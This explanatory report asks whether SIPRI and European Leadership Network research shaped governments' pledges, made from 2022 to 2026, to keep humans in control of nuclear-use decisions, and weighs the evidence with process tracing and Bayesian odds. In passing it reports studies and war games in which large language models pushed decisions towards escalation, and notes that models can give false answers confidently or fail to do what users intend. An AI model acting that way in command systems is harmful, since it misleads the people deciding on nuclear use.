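# Did SIPRI and European Leadership Network research influence state pledges of human control over nuclear use?

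## What have states promised about human control, and who are SIPRI and the ELN?

Since 2022 most nuclear-armed states have publicly declared that humans, not artificial intelligence (AI), will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The declarations include a British defence strategy, a working paper for a treaty conference and a sentence in the official accounts of a meeting between two presidents. They differ in what they cover, and none is a treaty. During the same years two European bodies, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the European Leadership Network (ELN), published research on AI and nuclear risk and urged governments to keep humans in control.

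By July 2026, seven governments had made some statement about human control over nuclear use, according to *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. Five are the states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear powers, known as the "P5": China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other two are India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea, which also have nuclear weapons, are not in the factsheet.

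### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems through which a country's leaders receive warning of an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to the forces that hold them. Governments keep the details secret and define the term differently. SIPRI explains in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that Chinese usage refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for following events, planning, deciding and directing forces.

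Early warning is the most obvious use for AI. Satellites and radars produce more data than people can read in the time available, and software that detects a missile launch sooner could give a leader more minutes to think. It could also raise a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system malfunctioned and reported an American missile attack that was not happening. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A machine-learning system would also have few examples to learn from, because there have been very few nuclear crises. A false alarm is most dangerous in a country that keeps the option of launching its missiles before incoming warheads land, as the United States does.

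The same pattern-finding techniques serve intelligence. Submarines and mobile launchers can survive a first strike because they are hard to locate, and AI could help to find them. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose work SIPRI cites, suggest that China and Russia increasingly worry about American tracking of their mobile missiles for this reason. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association and argues for tight limits on AI in nuclear operations. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he adds that a state that doubts its ability to retaliate has more reason to strike first in a crisis or to build more weapons.

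In planning, software could propose targets and rank possible responses. Kimball describes a leader with little time who receives an algorithm's list of countermoves. The leader still chooses, but people under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. SIPRI worries that officials may come to mistake the machine's suggestion for their own conclusion. It also cites several studies and war games in which large language models sped up decisions or pushed them towards escalation.

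The last stage is the transmission of orders to the crews who launch the weapons. SIPRI counts communications among the functions that AI might support, and software can do routine but useful work in keeping a network running under attack. But Kimball wants governments to prevent a direct link from warning software to launch by keeping the algorithms that assist warning and launch systems physically disconnected from the authority to launch.

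Outsiders know little about how far this has gone. Richard Correll, the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, as tools for interpreting large streams of data. His statement describes data analysis across the whole command and does not reveal what happens inside the warning or launch systems.

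### Humans in the loop and on the loop

Much of the vocabulary comes from the debate over conventional autonomous weapons. A human is "in the loop" when a system cannot act without a person's authorization. The US Department of Defense adopted a definition of this sort in 2012, which requires a human operator to select and authorize the specific targets. A human is "on the loop" when they supervise a system that acts by itself unless they stop it. Under full automation, no person has either role.

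For nuclear weapons, the difference is between a missile that launches only if somebody orders it and one that launches unless somebody stops it. But a person can be in the loop and still have almost no room for judgement. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. SIPRI reports that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. A person who had to approve a response in that time would formally be in control, but would rely heavily on what the instruments showed.

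A nuclear decision involves many steps, and a person may take the final one while software does most of the work in the earlier ones. How much of the process a state has promised to keep under human control therefore depends on the exact wording of its pledge.

### The pledges by date

A human-control pledge is a state's public commitment that humans will make, or stay involved in, decisions to use nuclear weapons. The main texts are these:

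- June 2022: the UK government, in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, promised "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, whatever use it makes of AI.
- July 2022: France, the United Kingdom and the United States, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.
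- October 2022: the Biden administration, in its Nuclear Posture Review, promised a human "in the loop" for the same range of actions.
- September 2024: governments at the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), including those of France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, endorsed a Blueprint for Action that repeats the formula of July 2022.
- November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
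- December 2025: the UN General Assembly, in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its resolution 80/23, demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems.

Unlike the other commitments, the resolution is a demand on the nuclear-armed states, not a promise by them. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *80th Session of the UN General Assembly*, 2026). All the nuclear-weapon states voted against it or abstained, according to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

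The promises differ in scope. If warning software reported an attack, planning software ranked four responses, and a president picked the first, the Biden–Xi affirmation would be satisfied because the president made the decision. Meeting the July 2022 formula would also depend on who controlled the warning and the ranking, because both informed the decision. Resolution 80/23 goes further and covers command systems as a whole.

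### Where governments stood by 2026

Several governments have since restated or extended their positions. The US Congress wrote a version of the principle into law in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The section makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Under that principle, a person must act for the order to take effect.

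The Trump administration kept the policy it inherited. The NPT's parties normally meet every five years to review how states are carrying out the treaty, and the nuclear powers are supposed to report on their own conduct. The United States (2026) told the review conference that it had recently released its national report. In that report, the administration pledged to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The passage omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which the Biden administration had used in 2022. It is hard to tell whether anyone meant something by the change, but the Arms Control Association treats the new wording as a reaffirmation of the old.

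Russia seems to have been the last of the five to commit itself. Its national report for the same conference said that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons, with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. It added, in the translation that Kimball quotes, that this approach "remains an immutable constant" as technology advances. In *Messages from Moscow*, a newsletter's close reading of the report, strategicsimplicity (2026) found the line encouraging and knew of no earlier Russian statement like it. The passage does not name AI, but it is firmer than earlier remarks by the head of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, which SIPRI quotes. He had said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technologies had not been fully studied, an objection that could lapse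 as the technology matures.

In its arms control white paper of 27 November 2025, China's government wrote that humans must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. This wording covers weapons in general. For nuclear forces, the extracts in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) describe a highly centralized command in which units follow the Central Military Commission's orders exactly, and the passage on command does not mention AI. Among the Chinese statements that the Arms Control Association has collected, only the 2024 affirmation with Biden mentions the decision to use nuclear weapons.

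France (2025) submitted its national report in March 2025, more than a year before the conference. In the section on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them, the French government recalled the 2022 commitment. It also reserved the decision for the president, as French doctrine has long done and as President Emmanuel Macron repeated in a speech in March 2026. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine likewise reserves the decision for its president. UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes* reports that the defence minister Lord Coaker told Parliament only the prime minister can authorize use, and declined to discuss command arrangements in detail. States with such rules gave up little by promising that a human would make the decision. It is harder for them to make promises about the steps before and after that decision.

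India and Pakistan, which are both outside the NPT, have backed human control. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control." Pakistan supported the principle in a submission to the United Nations and urged every nuclear-weapon state to endorse it.

Each of the five NPT nuclear powers has thus made some statement on human control, but the treaty's members have not agreed on a common text. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus. ICAN France (2026), the French branch of the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, pointed out that the last draft of the outcome document had already weakened the references to human control and the risks of AI.

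Governments also do not agree on what "human control" means. SIPRI warns that some may equate it with a human in the loop and others with a human on the loop, and no group of states has fully spelled out which actions count as "critical" to a nuclear decision. In December 2024 comments to the United Nations on military AI generally, Russia's government accepted human control as an important constraint but opposed writing the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it. American officials prefer the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

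### The two institutes

SIPRI is an independent research institute in Stockholm, founded in 1966, that studies armaments and arms control. Vincent Boulanin led its first large project on AI and nuclear risk, with Lora Saalman, Petr Topychkanov, Fei Su and others. Its researchers have since turned to defining what human control should cover. In *Pragmatic Approaches*, they assume that states broadly agree on the principle and ask which functions and systems it should govern.

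Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, founded the ELN in 2011 as a London-based network of past, present and future European leaders. It publishes security research alongside its members' political work. *Overcoming disunity* (2020), which the ELN published before it turned to AI, came out of a ten-month effort to find common ground among the five NPT powers. Its main study of AI in nuclear command is *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023), part of a project that the US State Department supported. Alice Saltini was then the ELN's research coordinator and now advises on AI and nuclear policy at the Institute for Security and Technology. The ELN has published on the subject since she left, including a July 2026 commentary by Oliver Meier that argues against relying on private companies to prevent a nuclear war caused by AI.

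Both institutes favoured something that governments also promised, but the dates give reason to doubt that the institutes influenced those promises. Saltini's report appeared in November 2023, more than a year after the British strategy and the three-power working paper and a year before Biden and Xi met. SIPRI had begun its work earlier. The question is whether governments would have made these pledges anyway, at the same times and in much the same words, if neither institute had published anything on the subject.

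## What would show that research influenced a pledge?

Research by SIPRI or the ELN influenced a pledge if, without it, the pledge would have been absent, later, worded differently or adopted by fewer states. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the research, so a claim of influence has to rest on indirect evidence, such as dates, drafts, borrowed phrases and later testimony from people who took part. The main rival explanation is parallel advocacy, in which the institutes urged a step that governments took for other reasons. If an institute recommended human control and a government then promised it, that sequence is consistent with both explanations.

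### Four things research might do

A report or briefing could lead officials who had given no thought to AI in nuclear command to start considering a pledge. Evidence of this would be the date when the topic first appears in a ministry's papers, and what its staff had been reading at the time.

Research could also shape a pledge's wording. Suppose officials meant to promise only that a president would decide, but a study of warning software persuaded them to cover "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision. The research would then have changed the pledge without having caused it. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, explains why such details matter. Within a single case, a researcher can see that one event followed another, but not that the first caused the second. Wang's partial solution is to examine the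 visible features of the outcome, because different causes tend to produce different features. His examples include the timing and pace of political events, and the same reasoning applies to the wording of a pledge. The phrase "human control" is weak evidence of influence, because diplomats had used it for years in the debate over autonomous weapons. An unusual phrase that also appeared in a report would be stronger evidence, and a mistake copied from the report would be stronger than either.

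A third possibility is that research helped a pledge spread. An institute that brings together experts from several countries might pass one state's wording to another, even if it had no part in writing it. The relevant evidence is the order in which states adopted the wording and the contacts each had beforehand.

Finally, research could give a pledge a definite meaning. For example, a later official text might take its list of "critical" actions from an institute. This is the only one of the four effects that is possible after a state has made its pledge.

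### Process tracing

Political scientists often use process tracing for such questions, testing rival explanations of a single event against the evidence each should have left. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests, which differ in whether failing rules out an explanation and whether passing establishes it.

A *straw in the wind* is evidence that is neither necessary nor sufficient to show influence. If an official who worked on the British strategy of 2022 had attended a SIPRI workshop the year before, influence would be slightly more plausible. But officials attend many workshops, and this official might have gone to explain a policy the ministry had already chosen.

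A *hoop test* is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible. Research can influence a pledge only if it reaches the drafters before they settle the text, so a report published after the pledge fails the test. Saltini's November 2023 report fails for all the 2022 pledges but passes for the Biden–Xi affirmation of November 2024. Passing proves little, since many other documents on AI and nuclear weapons also appeared before that affirmation.

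The publication date is a slightly crude hoop test, though, because researchers brief officials and circulate drafts. An institute whose report came out after a pledge may have made the same argument in a meeting two years earlier. Collier allows for this difficulty in his running example, the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a savage blow has killed a racehorse trainer. A timid suspect is innocent if timid people never strike such blows, but only less likely to be guilty if they seldom do. Similarly, a late publication date rules out the published report as a cause of the pledge, but only makes it less likely that the institute influenced it.

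A *smoking gun* is enough to establish an explanation, but its absence does not refute one. One example would be an early draft of the three-power working paper that contained a paragraph copied from an ELN publication and a margin note naming the source. This would establish that the ELN influenced the wording, but not whether the three governments would have made the pledge without the ELN's work.

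A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. A complete drafting file might do this if it showed that officials had no plan to mention AI, that they added the commitment because of an institute's briefing, and that no other adviser had proposed it. Collier notes that single tests this strong are rare in social science, and researchers usually have to combine weaker ones. Sherlock Holmes, for example, has little direct evidence against the horse, but he clears the two human suspects. Elimination works only if the list of suspects is complete. For a nuclear pledge, the possible influences include military staffs and allied governments, whose advice may never become public.

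### Working with odds

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the four categories, because evidence can be more or less telling by any degree. They ask instead how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a change in the odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

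The prior odds are how likely influence is, compared with parallel advocacy, before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding that evidence if the research influenced the pledge, divided by the probability of finding it under parallel advocacy. The posterior odds are the odds a reasonable person should assign after considering the evidence.

This example uses illustrative figures, not measured ones, and starts with a 20% chance of influence (odds of 1:4). The evidence is that an institute recommended human control before the pledge. If research influenced the pledge, such a recommendation is nearly certain, say 0.95, though influence could have come through private conversation alone. Under parallel advocacy it is still likely, say 0.7, because human control is a popular and fairly obvious recommendation.

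1/4 × 0.95/0.7 ≈ 0.34, or about 1:3

The chance of influence has risen from 20% to about 25%. Suppose instead that a drafter of the pledge says on the record that an institute's report was its source. Few drafters would say so even if it were true, so the probability of such a statement is perhaps 0.2 if the research influenced the pledge and perhaps 0.01 if there was only parallel advocacy.

1/4 × 0.2/0.01 = 5, or 5:1

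That is a chance of about 83%. An acknowledgement would probably not appear even if the influence was real, but finding one raises the odds of influence much more than finding a matching recommendation, which would probably appear even without any influence.

Readers may dispute the prior. Fairfield and Charman suggest starting from even odds, or trying several priors to see how much the conclusion depends on them. With even prior odds, the earlier recommendation gives odds of about 1.4:1 that research influenced the pledge, and the acknowledgement gives 20:1.

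Fairfield and Charman also express the strength of evidence in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that readers can compare it with sound. The earlier recommendation comes to 1.3 decibels, which is below the smallest change in loudness that people notice, roughly 3 decibels. The drafter's acknowledgement comes to 13, which makes it good evidence but not decisive. They would call evidence decisive at around 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1.

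They warn that the rival explanation must be specific, because "no influence" covers too many different stories to have a usable probability. An institute's matching recommendation would be something of a coincidence if the government was restating an old rule about presidential authority, but it would be expected if both took the idea from the same earlier source. They also warn against counting the same information twice. Once SIPRI has recommended human control, a similar recommendation from the ELN should barely change the odds of influence, since researchers in a small field read one another's work.

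Rival explanations can also both be partly true, as Collier accepted in a 2019 addendum. A government might make a pledge for its own reasons but take the wording from a report. The odds that research influenced the wording would then be high, while the odds that it put the pledge on the agenda would be low, and a single figure for "influence" would not show that difference.

Researchers have to make these judgements anyway, and the Bayesian form makes them visible. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports this as a colleague's answer to the concern that invented numbers may look like false precision. In this case, the Bayesian form gives a usable standard of proof, which is that a finding of influence needs at least one piece of evidence that parallel advocacy would seldom produce. A matching recommendation published before the pledge does not meet that standard.

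### Claims of credit and denials

Much of the testimony about think tanks comes from people with a reason to distort it. In *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, the political scientist Abelson reports that directors are cautious when scholars ask about their influence. The head of one Canadian institute told him that measuring its impact was "virtually impossible". But directors claim enormous influence when they speak to possible funders, and cite press mentions, downloads and appearances before legislatures. Abelson objects that these figures measure an institute's activity and provide very little information about what governments decided.

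The usual indicators of think-tank impact are little help in showing whether research influenced a pledge. Bressan and Hoxtell (2023), in *Whose Bright Idea Was That*, group them under organization, activities, reputation and reach. An institute could do well on all four even if governments would have done the same without it. According to a commentary from On Think Tanks, claims of influence rarely address what would have happened without the institute's study, and somebody else would probably have done the work eventually.

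Officials have the opposite incentive, because a defence ministry wants its nuclear policy to look like its own and gains nothing by telling allies and adversaries that it took a position from a think tank. Fairfield and Charman advise treating testimony as the fact that a particular person said a particular thing, and considering how likely that person was to say it under each explanation. An institute is likely to claim credit, and an official to deny influence, whether or not the research mattered, so neither statement changes the odds much. The figure of 0.01 in the example fits a drafter who names a report as the source of a pledge. Diplomats also thank institutes out of courtesy, so the figure would be much higher for thanks at a conference, and the likelihood ratio correspondingly smaller.

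Government funding can reverse the direction of influence. A ministry that already favours human control may fund a study of AI in nuclear command that then recommends it. The ministry need not pressure the researchers, because it can choose people who already agree with it. The State Department's support for Saltini's project makes this a real possibility for the ELN. In the worked example, such funding might raise the probability of a matching recommendation under parallel advocacy from 0.7 to 0.9, and a match would then move odds of 1:4 only to about 1:3.8. A ministry may also fund research because it is undecided, in which case the funding is a sign of access.

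There may be no clear boundary between research and policy for an idea to cross. Stone points out in *Garbage Cans, Recycling Bins or Think Tanks?* that the common picture of a think tank as a "bridge" assumes such a boundary is discernible. The ELN does not fit that picture well because its members include politicians.

### What experts did for arms control

Experts seem to have changed nuclear policy before. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American group of experts played a key role in creating the shared understanding and practice of nuclear arms control. Leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations of one depended partly on these experts' theories and abstract models. Governments likewise have little or no experience of how AI in nuclear command would behave in a crisis.

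Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to the collection that includes Adler's study, calls such groups "epistemic communities". Their members have recognized expertise and share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging knowledge, and a policy aim. Haas expects them to matter most when decision-makers are uncertain and have no strong views of their own, and he adds that the distribution of power among states limits what they can achieve. Presidents and prime ministers already have strong views that they should be the ones to order a nuclear launch, so they hardly needed experts to persuade them. They are less likely to have settled views on whether software may filter warnings or rank targets. On Haas's account, research had a better chance of affecting the wording or meaning of the pledges than of affecting the basic promise.

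Haas calls the methods for demonstrating such influence "straightforward but painstaking". A researcher has to identify the expert community's members and beliefs, trace their activities, show their effect on decision-makers at particular times, and name the credible alternatives that their influence closed off. The researcher also has to examine other explanations just as carefully. Haas recommends comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and the years before their activity with the years after.

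Several of these steps are hard to carry out for SIPRI and the ELN. A government that made no pledge would probably have said nothing on the subject, because governments were not announcing plans to let AI decide on a launch. A comparison requires a nuclear-armed state that the research did not reach, which is hard to find because anyone can download the reports. Even if experts as a group persuaded governments, they may not have needed these two institutes to do so, since others were giving similar advice.

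### When the drafts are secret

Governments seldom publish drafts of nuclear policy, so most of the evidence that would show whether research influenced a pledge is missing. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte, 2021) advises researchers to work out how the people involved decide whether to leave a record. If those people would have had reason to leave no record even of research that influenced them, the lack of one is not evidence against influence.

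Nuclear drafters have reasons not to acknowledge research that influenced them. Secrecy rules cover their papers, and the finished text may be a single sentence, as in the Biden–Xi affirmation, with no room for sources. Their silence is therefore weak evidence against influence. In the worked example, if a drafter would acknowledge influence with probability 0.2 when it was real and 0.01 when it was not, the probabilities of silence are 0.8 and 0.99, so silence lowers the odds of influence only from 1:4 to about 1:5. If secrecy made both kinds of acknowledgement ten times rarer, an acknowledgement would still multiply the odds by 20, but silence would barely change them.

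In United Nations debates, delegations speak in public and governments send in written submissions. A delegation that relied on an institute's work would have less reason to hide it there, so a missing reference is stronger evidence against influence than it would be in a nuclear strategy.

Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte also suggest indirect tests, which use evidence from outside the case about how the same kinds of people behave. A researcher without access to nuclear drafts could study how the same ministries use think-tank reports on less secret subjects. That would show whether such influence is plausible, though not whether it happened in 2022 or 2024.

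Secrecy isn't evidence of influence either. The secret files might contain an official's notes on a SIPRI report, but they might equally contain a military staff paper that settled the wording of the pledge before any institute had published on the subject.

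## What did the two institutes recommend, and when?

Both institutes called for human control over nuclear use before any of the governments promised it. SIPRI did so in June 2020, two years before the British strategy, and the ELN did so in two workshop reports in the first half of 2021. Alice Saltini's study of November 2023 came too late to influence the 2022 pledges, but the earlier texts did not, so timing alone cannot rule out either institute. Comparing the wording is more useful, because the institutes also asked for much that the governments left out.

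### SIPRI's proposals of 2020

In its first project on the subject, which ran for two years, SIPRI compared how experts in different regions expected machine learning and autonomous systems to affect nuclear deterrence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) collected the Euro-Atlantic views, and companion volumes covered East and South Asia. The project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), contains the recommendations.

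In the report's chapter on reducing risk, the first lesson Boulanin and colleagues draw from past failures of automated systems is that humans should remain in the loop. Their main example is Petrov's judgement in 1983. They derive two rules from this lesson. The first, for which they cite John Borrie's chapter in the 2019 volume, is that engineers should keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that launch weapons, with people as the link between them. The second is that people should be the final interpreters of warning data and the only ones who can authorize a launch.

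The report argues that giving a person the final decision is not enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries fired on friendly forces even though human operators had the final say. The report therefore recommends better training for operators, and displays that show them what the system is doing. It also suggests training two algorithms on different data sets to detect the same incoming missile, so that one can catch the other's mistakes.

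The proposal closest to the later pledges is for policymakers in nuclear-armed states to commit to "maintain human control over nuclear launch decision". It appears in a chart near the end that sorts about twenty measures by who could take them and whether a state could act alone. According to the main text, a state could also guarantee that its launch decisions are not fully automated.

SIPRI gave human control little prominence. The report's four main recommendations are to raise awareness, increase transparency, work together on the problems of AI and agree on limits to its nuclear uses. Human control appears as an example of what states could be transparent about, and again in the discussion of limits.

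That discussion also covers binding law. States might ban fully automated nuclear command and control, which would draw a clear line and leave them free to use AI elsewhere in their forces. Or they might accept an obligation to keep "meaningful human control" of the launch decision. A ban would be hard to verify because inspectors would have to read the code, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them. Boulanin and colleagues thought such a treaty might have to do without inspections, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. Most participants in SIPRI's workshops considered any new arms control agreement premature. Under the final recommendations, which are milder than the chapter, states could agree that a fully automated system is "unacceptable".

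The report also recommended negotiating in the General Assembly's First Committee, which it described as the only UN forum suited to the subject. It described the NPT's meetings as too crowded and too short of technical expertise for serious discussion. France, the United Kingdom and the United States nevertheless made their 2022 promise in a paper for the NPT review conference. This is weak evidence that they were not following SIPRI's plan, because they could have taken the idea from the report and ignored its advice about the forum.

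Boulanin and colleagues also wanted Russia and the United States to renounce the first use of nuclear weapons and to take their forces off high alert. They admitted that both steps were unlikely, and neither country had taken either one by the end of 2024. The commitment governments did make was one of the least demanding on SIPRI's list. They would probably have chosen it whether they were acting for their own reasons or had read the report and wanted something easy.

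### Where SIPRI found support for human control

Two passages in the 2020 report suggest that SIPRI picked up the idea from others as well as spreading it. The first describes the workshops, whose participants came from all five NPT nuclear powers and other countries. They disagreed about a great deal, and some of the Russians and Americans rejected the authors' case for no-first-use policies. But using AI to automate nuclear command and control completely "seemed to make all workshop participants uncomfortable". They thought it was morally wrong and likely to cause a nuclear war by accident, and SIPRI did not have to persuade them of this.

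In 2020 the nuclear-armed states had published very little on AI in their own nuclear systems, so in the second passage Boulanin and colleagues used the states' statements about lethal autonomous weapons. They deduced that the states saw a need for humans to keep a form of meaningful control over any nuclear launch decision. SIPRI was therefore recommending that governments commit to something it believed they already accepted.

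If SIPRI was right about that, its research could hardly have changed what governments intended, but it could still have changed what they said in public. A state that privately intends to keep humans in charge gains nothing abroad from that policy if its rivals suspect otherwise. The report argues at length that AI is easy to misperceive and that governments should be more open about how they use it, which might have given officials a good reason to publish a commitment.

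The two passages still weaken the case for influence. A matching recommendation is more likely under parallel advocacy when the institute based it partly on the governments' own statements, so the match is even weaker evidence of influence than in the worked example above.

### What the ELN published before the 2022 pledges

The ELN took up AI as part of a wider project on how several new technologies could affect a nuclear crisis at once. The project began in 2020 and held its pilot workshop online on 15 January 2021. The participants, mostly former senior officials and military commanders, had to imagine advising a nuclear-armed democracy under attack. In one version, a satellite collision blinds several major powers, malware corrupts the AI that sorts incoming reports, and several convincing deepfakes of the enemy's leaders appear.

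In *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity*, Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey (2021) concluded that "we need to ensure a human remains in the decision making process". They described the human-in-the-loop principle as the ultimate safety standard for any future crisis. But they noted that unaided people cannot work at machine speed, and asked whether governments that adopt the new technologies while trying to keep control of the hardest decisions might only create "an illusion of control".

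A larger workshop followed in March, with 78 people on its first day. *New technologies, complexity, nuclear decision making and arms control* (Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey, 2021), published in June, presents the results under six policy takeaways. The second begins "Human control in decisions must be maintained". Participants agreed unanimously that losing such control could be disastrous. Several doubted that human control could last, because people may be unable to keep up with the flow of information. Some argued that the nuclear-weapon states should reach agreements to shield nuclear decision-making from AI.

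According to the June report, participants discussed the responsibility of nuclear-armed states to ensure meaningful human control "on all decision-making processes". This covers more than the launch decision and resembles the July 2022 pledge, which covers both the actions that inform a decision and those that carry it out. The report also urged the P5 to discuss their nuclear postures before the next NPT review conference, where the three Western powers presented the pledge.

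This makes the June 2021 report the best candidate for an ELN contribution to the 2022 wording, but not a strong one. It summarizes a discussion and does not propose text for governments to adopt. The distinctive phrase in the three-power formula, "informing and executing", does not appear in that report, the March report or SIPRI's recommendations. Both institutes wrote of "meaningful" human control, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons, but none of the main pledges up to 2024 uses that adjective. Some governments dislike the word and may have dropped it on purpose, so its absence is only slight evidence against influence.

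As with SIPRI, the participants in the European Leadership Network's project seem to have favored human control before they arrived. The network's *Nuclear and New Technologies*, which describes the project, reports that the former practitioners at the pilot workshop showed "a strong desire to keep a human in the loop". Some of them had helped to run nuclear forces, where human authorization was already the rule.

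Human control was only one of the ELN's themes. In September 2021 it held a workshop for younger experts, and its *Emerging & disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons decision making* (2021) lists among the risks that people may not know whether they are in or out of the loop. The remedies it suggests include clearer signals of intent, open lines of communication and better training, but not a pledge on human control. The ELN's last report on the subject before the pledges was *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, by Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022). All three worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, so expertise was moving from a government laboratory to the institute.

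### Saltini's study of the five nuclear powers

For the November 2023 study, the European Leadership Network (ELN) commissioned experts outside government to survey Chinese, French, Russian and British thinking. *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) is the British survey. Saltini covered the United States from open sources. Experts then discussed the surveys at one workshop. At another, they played two crisis exercises in which an opponent had put AI into its nuclear command or was using AI-enhanced tools. Many players preferred older systems to AI, even for analysing data. Players were more willing to accept a machine's advice when it matched what they already wanted to do, and the younger ones seemed to trust it more.

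Saltini found that all five states accepted the need for a human in the loop, but some did so more clearly than others. She treated the British and French commitments as already made and described the American position as explicit. Russia valued human judgement but had not made clear how much control it meant. China supported human control of weapons in its official texts but had not said whether this covered AI in nuclear systems. The evidence that it did came from scholars, policy experts and some military officers speaking unofficially.

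The 2022 pledges were therefore part of Saltini's evidence, so her study could not have influenced them. It could have influenced China, because it identified a gap in China's public position that Xi's affirmation with Biden filled a year later.

Her main proposal went well beyond requiring human control. She wanted the five states to stop integrating high-risk AI models into the most sensitive parts of NC3, and she offered a framework for deciding which models are high-risk. Half of the framework concerns the technology: how well people can understand the model's reasoning, how many kinds of task it can handle, how well it performs, how much it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Reliability includes the model's tendency to give false answers confidently, its vulnerability to hackers, and the chance that it will not do what its users intend.

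The other half concerns the job the AI system does. Saltini rates monitoring a system's health as low impact, analysing sensor data as moderate, suggesting a course of action in a crisis as high and autonomous retaliation as very high. She also asks how much the system does without supervision. A large language model that advised a president during a crisis would score badly, because it is opaque, sometimes wrong and close to the decision. The president would still make the choice, so this arrangement would satisfy a simple human-control pledge but break the moratorium.

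The framework was a first draft with no numerical scores or cut-off. Saltini left it to others to turn it into a scoring system, so a government could not have applied the moratorium as written. The moratorium would last until the models were "entirely interpretable" and their technical risks solved. She reported that research on interpretability had so far produced little, which made this close to an indefinite ban. She suggested the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul and the UN's Summit of the Future as places to discuss the moratorium. The governments in Seoul endorsed the July 2022 formula on human control but did not endorse a moratorium.

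She proposed human control for the less risky models. She said the five states should hold a common position on keeping a human in the loop for any launch decision. American officials should also talk directly to their Chinese and Russian counterparts about retaining human control and the danger of relying too much on automation. She suggested that outside experts could work on practical questions, such as how to test systems and make supervision effective.

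Of everything the two institutes published, the advice on direct talks most closely matches what happened in November 2024. It specifies the two countries, the official channel and the subject. Saltini presented her findings almost exactly a year earlier, on 13 November 2023, at *The Risks That AI Poses for Nuclear Decision-Making* (2023), an event the Arms Control Association hosted with the ELN. But anyone concerned about AI and nuclear war would probably have suggested that Washington talk to Beijing. The two presidents also affirmed only the milder part of her advice, which all five governments already accepted.

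### The last papers before Biden and Xi met

SIPRI's next publication on the subject was *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (SIPRI 2024), a background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh released two months before the presidents met. It makes no recommendation on human control, so it supports the case for influence less than its date suggests. Chernavskikh asked whether states were technically able to put advanced AI into their nuclear forces, and he described the paper as groundwork for later thinking about governance.

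Chernavskikh found many obstacles to integrating the models. They produce false statements, and their operators cannot trace how they reach an answer. Governments also keep their red lines vague on purpose, which software may handle badly. Resources are unevenly spread. Russia, for instance, cannot make advanced chips and depends on imports. He concluded that integration was not inevitable and that some states might decide it was not worthwhile. An official who read this could have inferred that promising human control would mean giving up little for now, but the paper does not make that argument.

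By then the ELN had produced a Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework for governments. According to the European Leadership Network's *ELN workshop report* (2024), it held a workshop on 29 and 30 October 2024 on how experimental AI prototypes might improve decisions and reduce nuclear risks. The workshop took place about two weeks before the Biden–Xi meeting, and officials had probably already settled most of what the leaders would announce.

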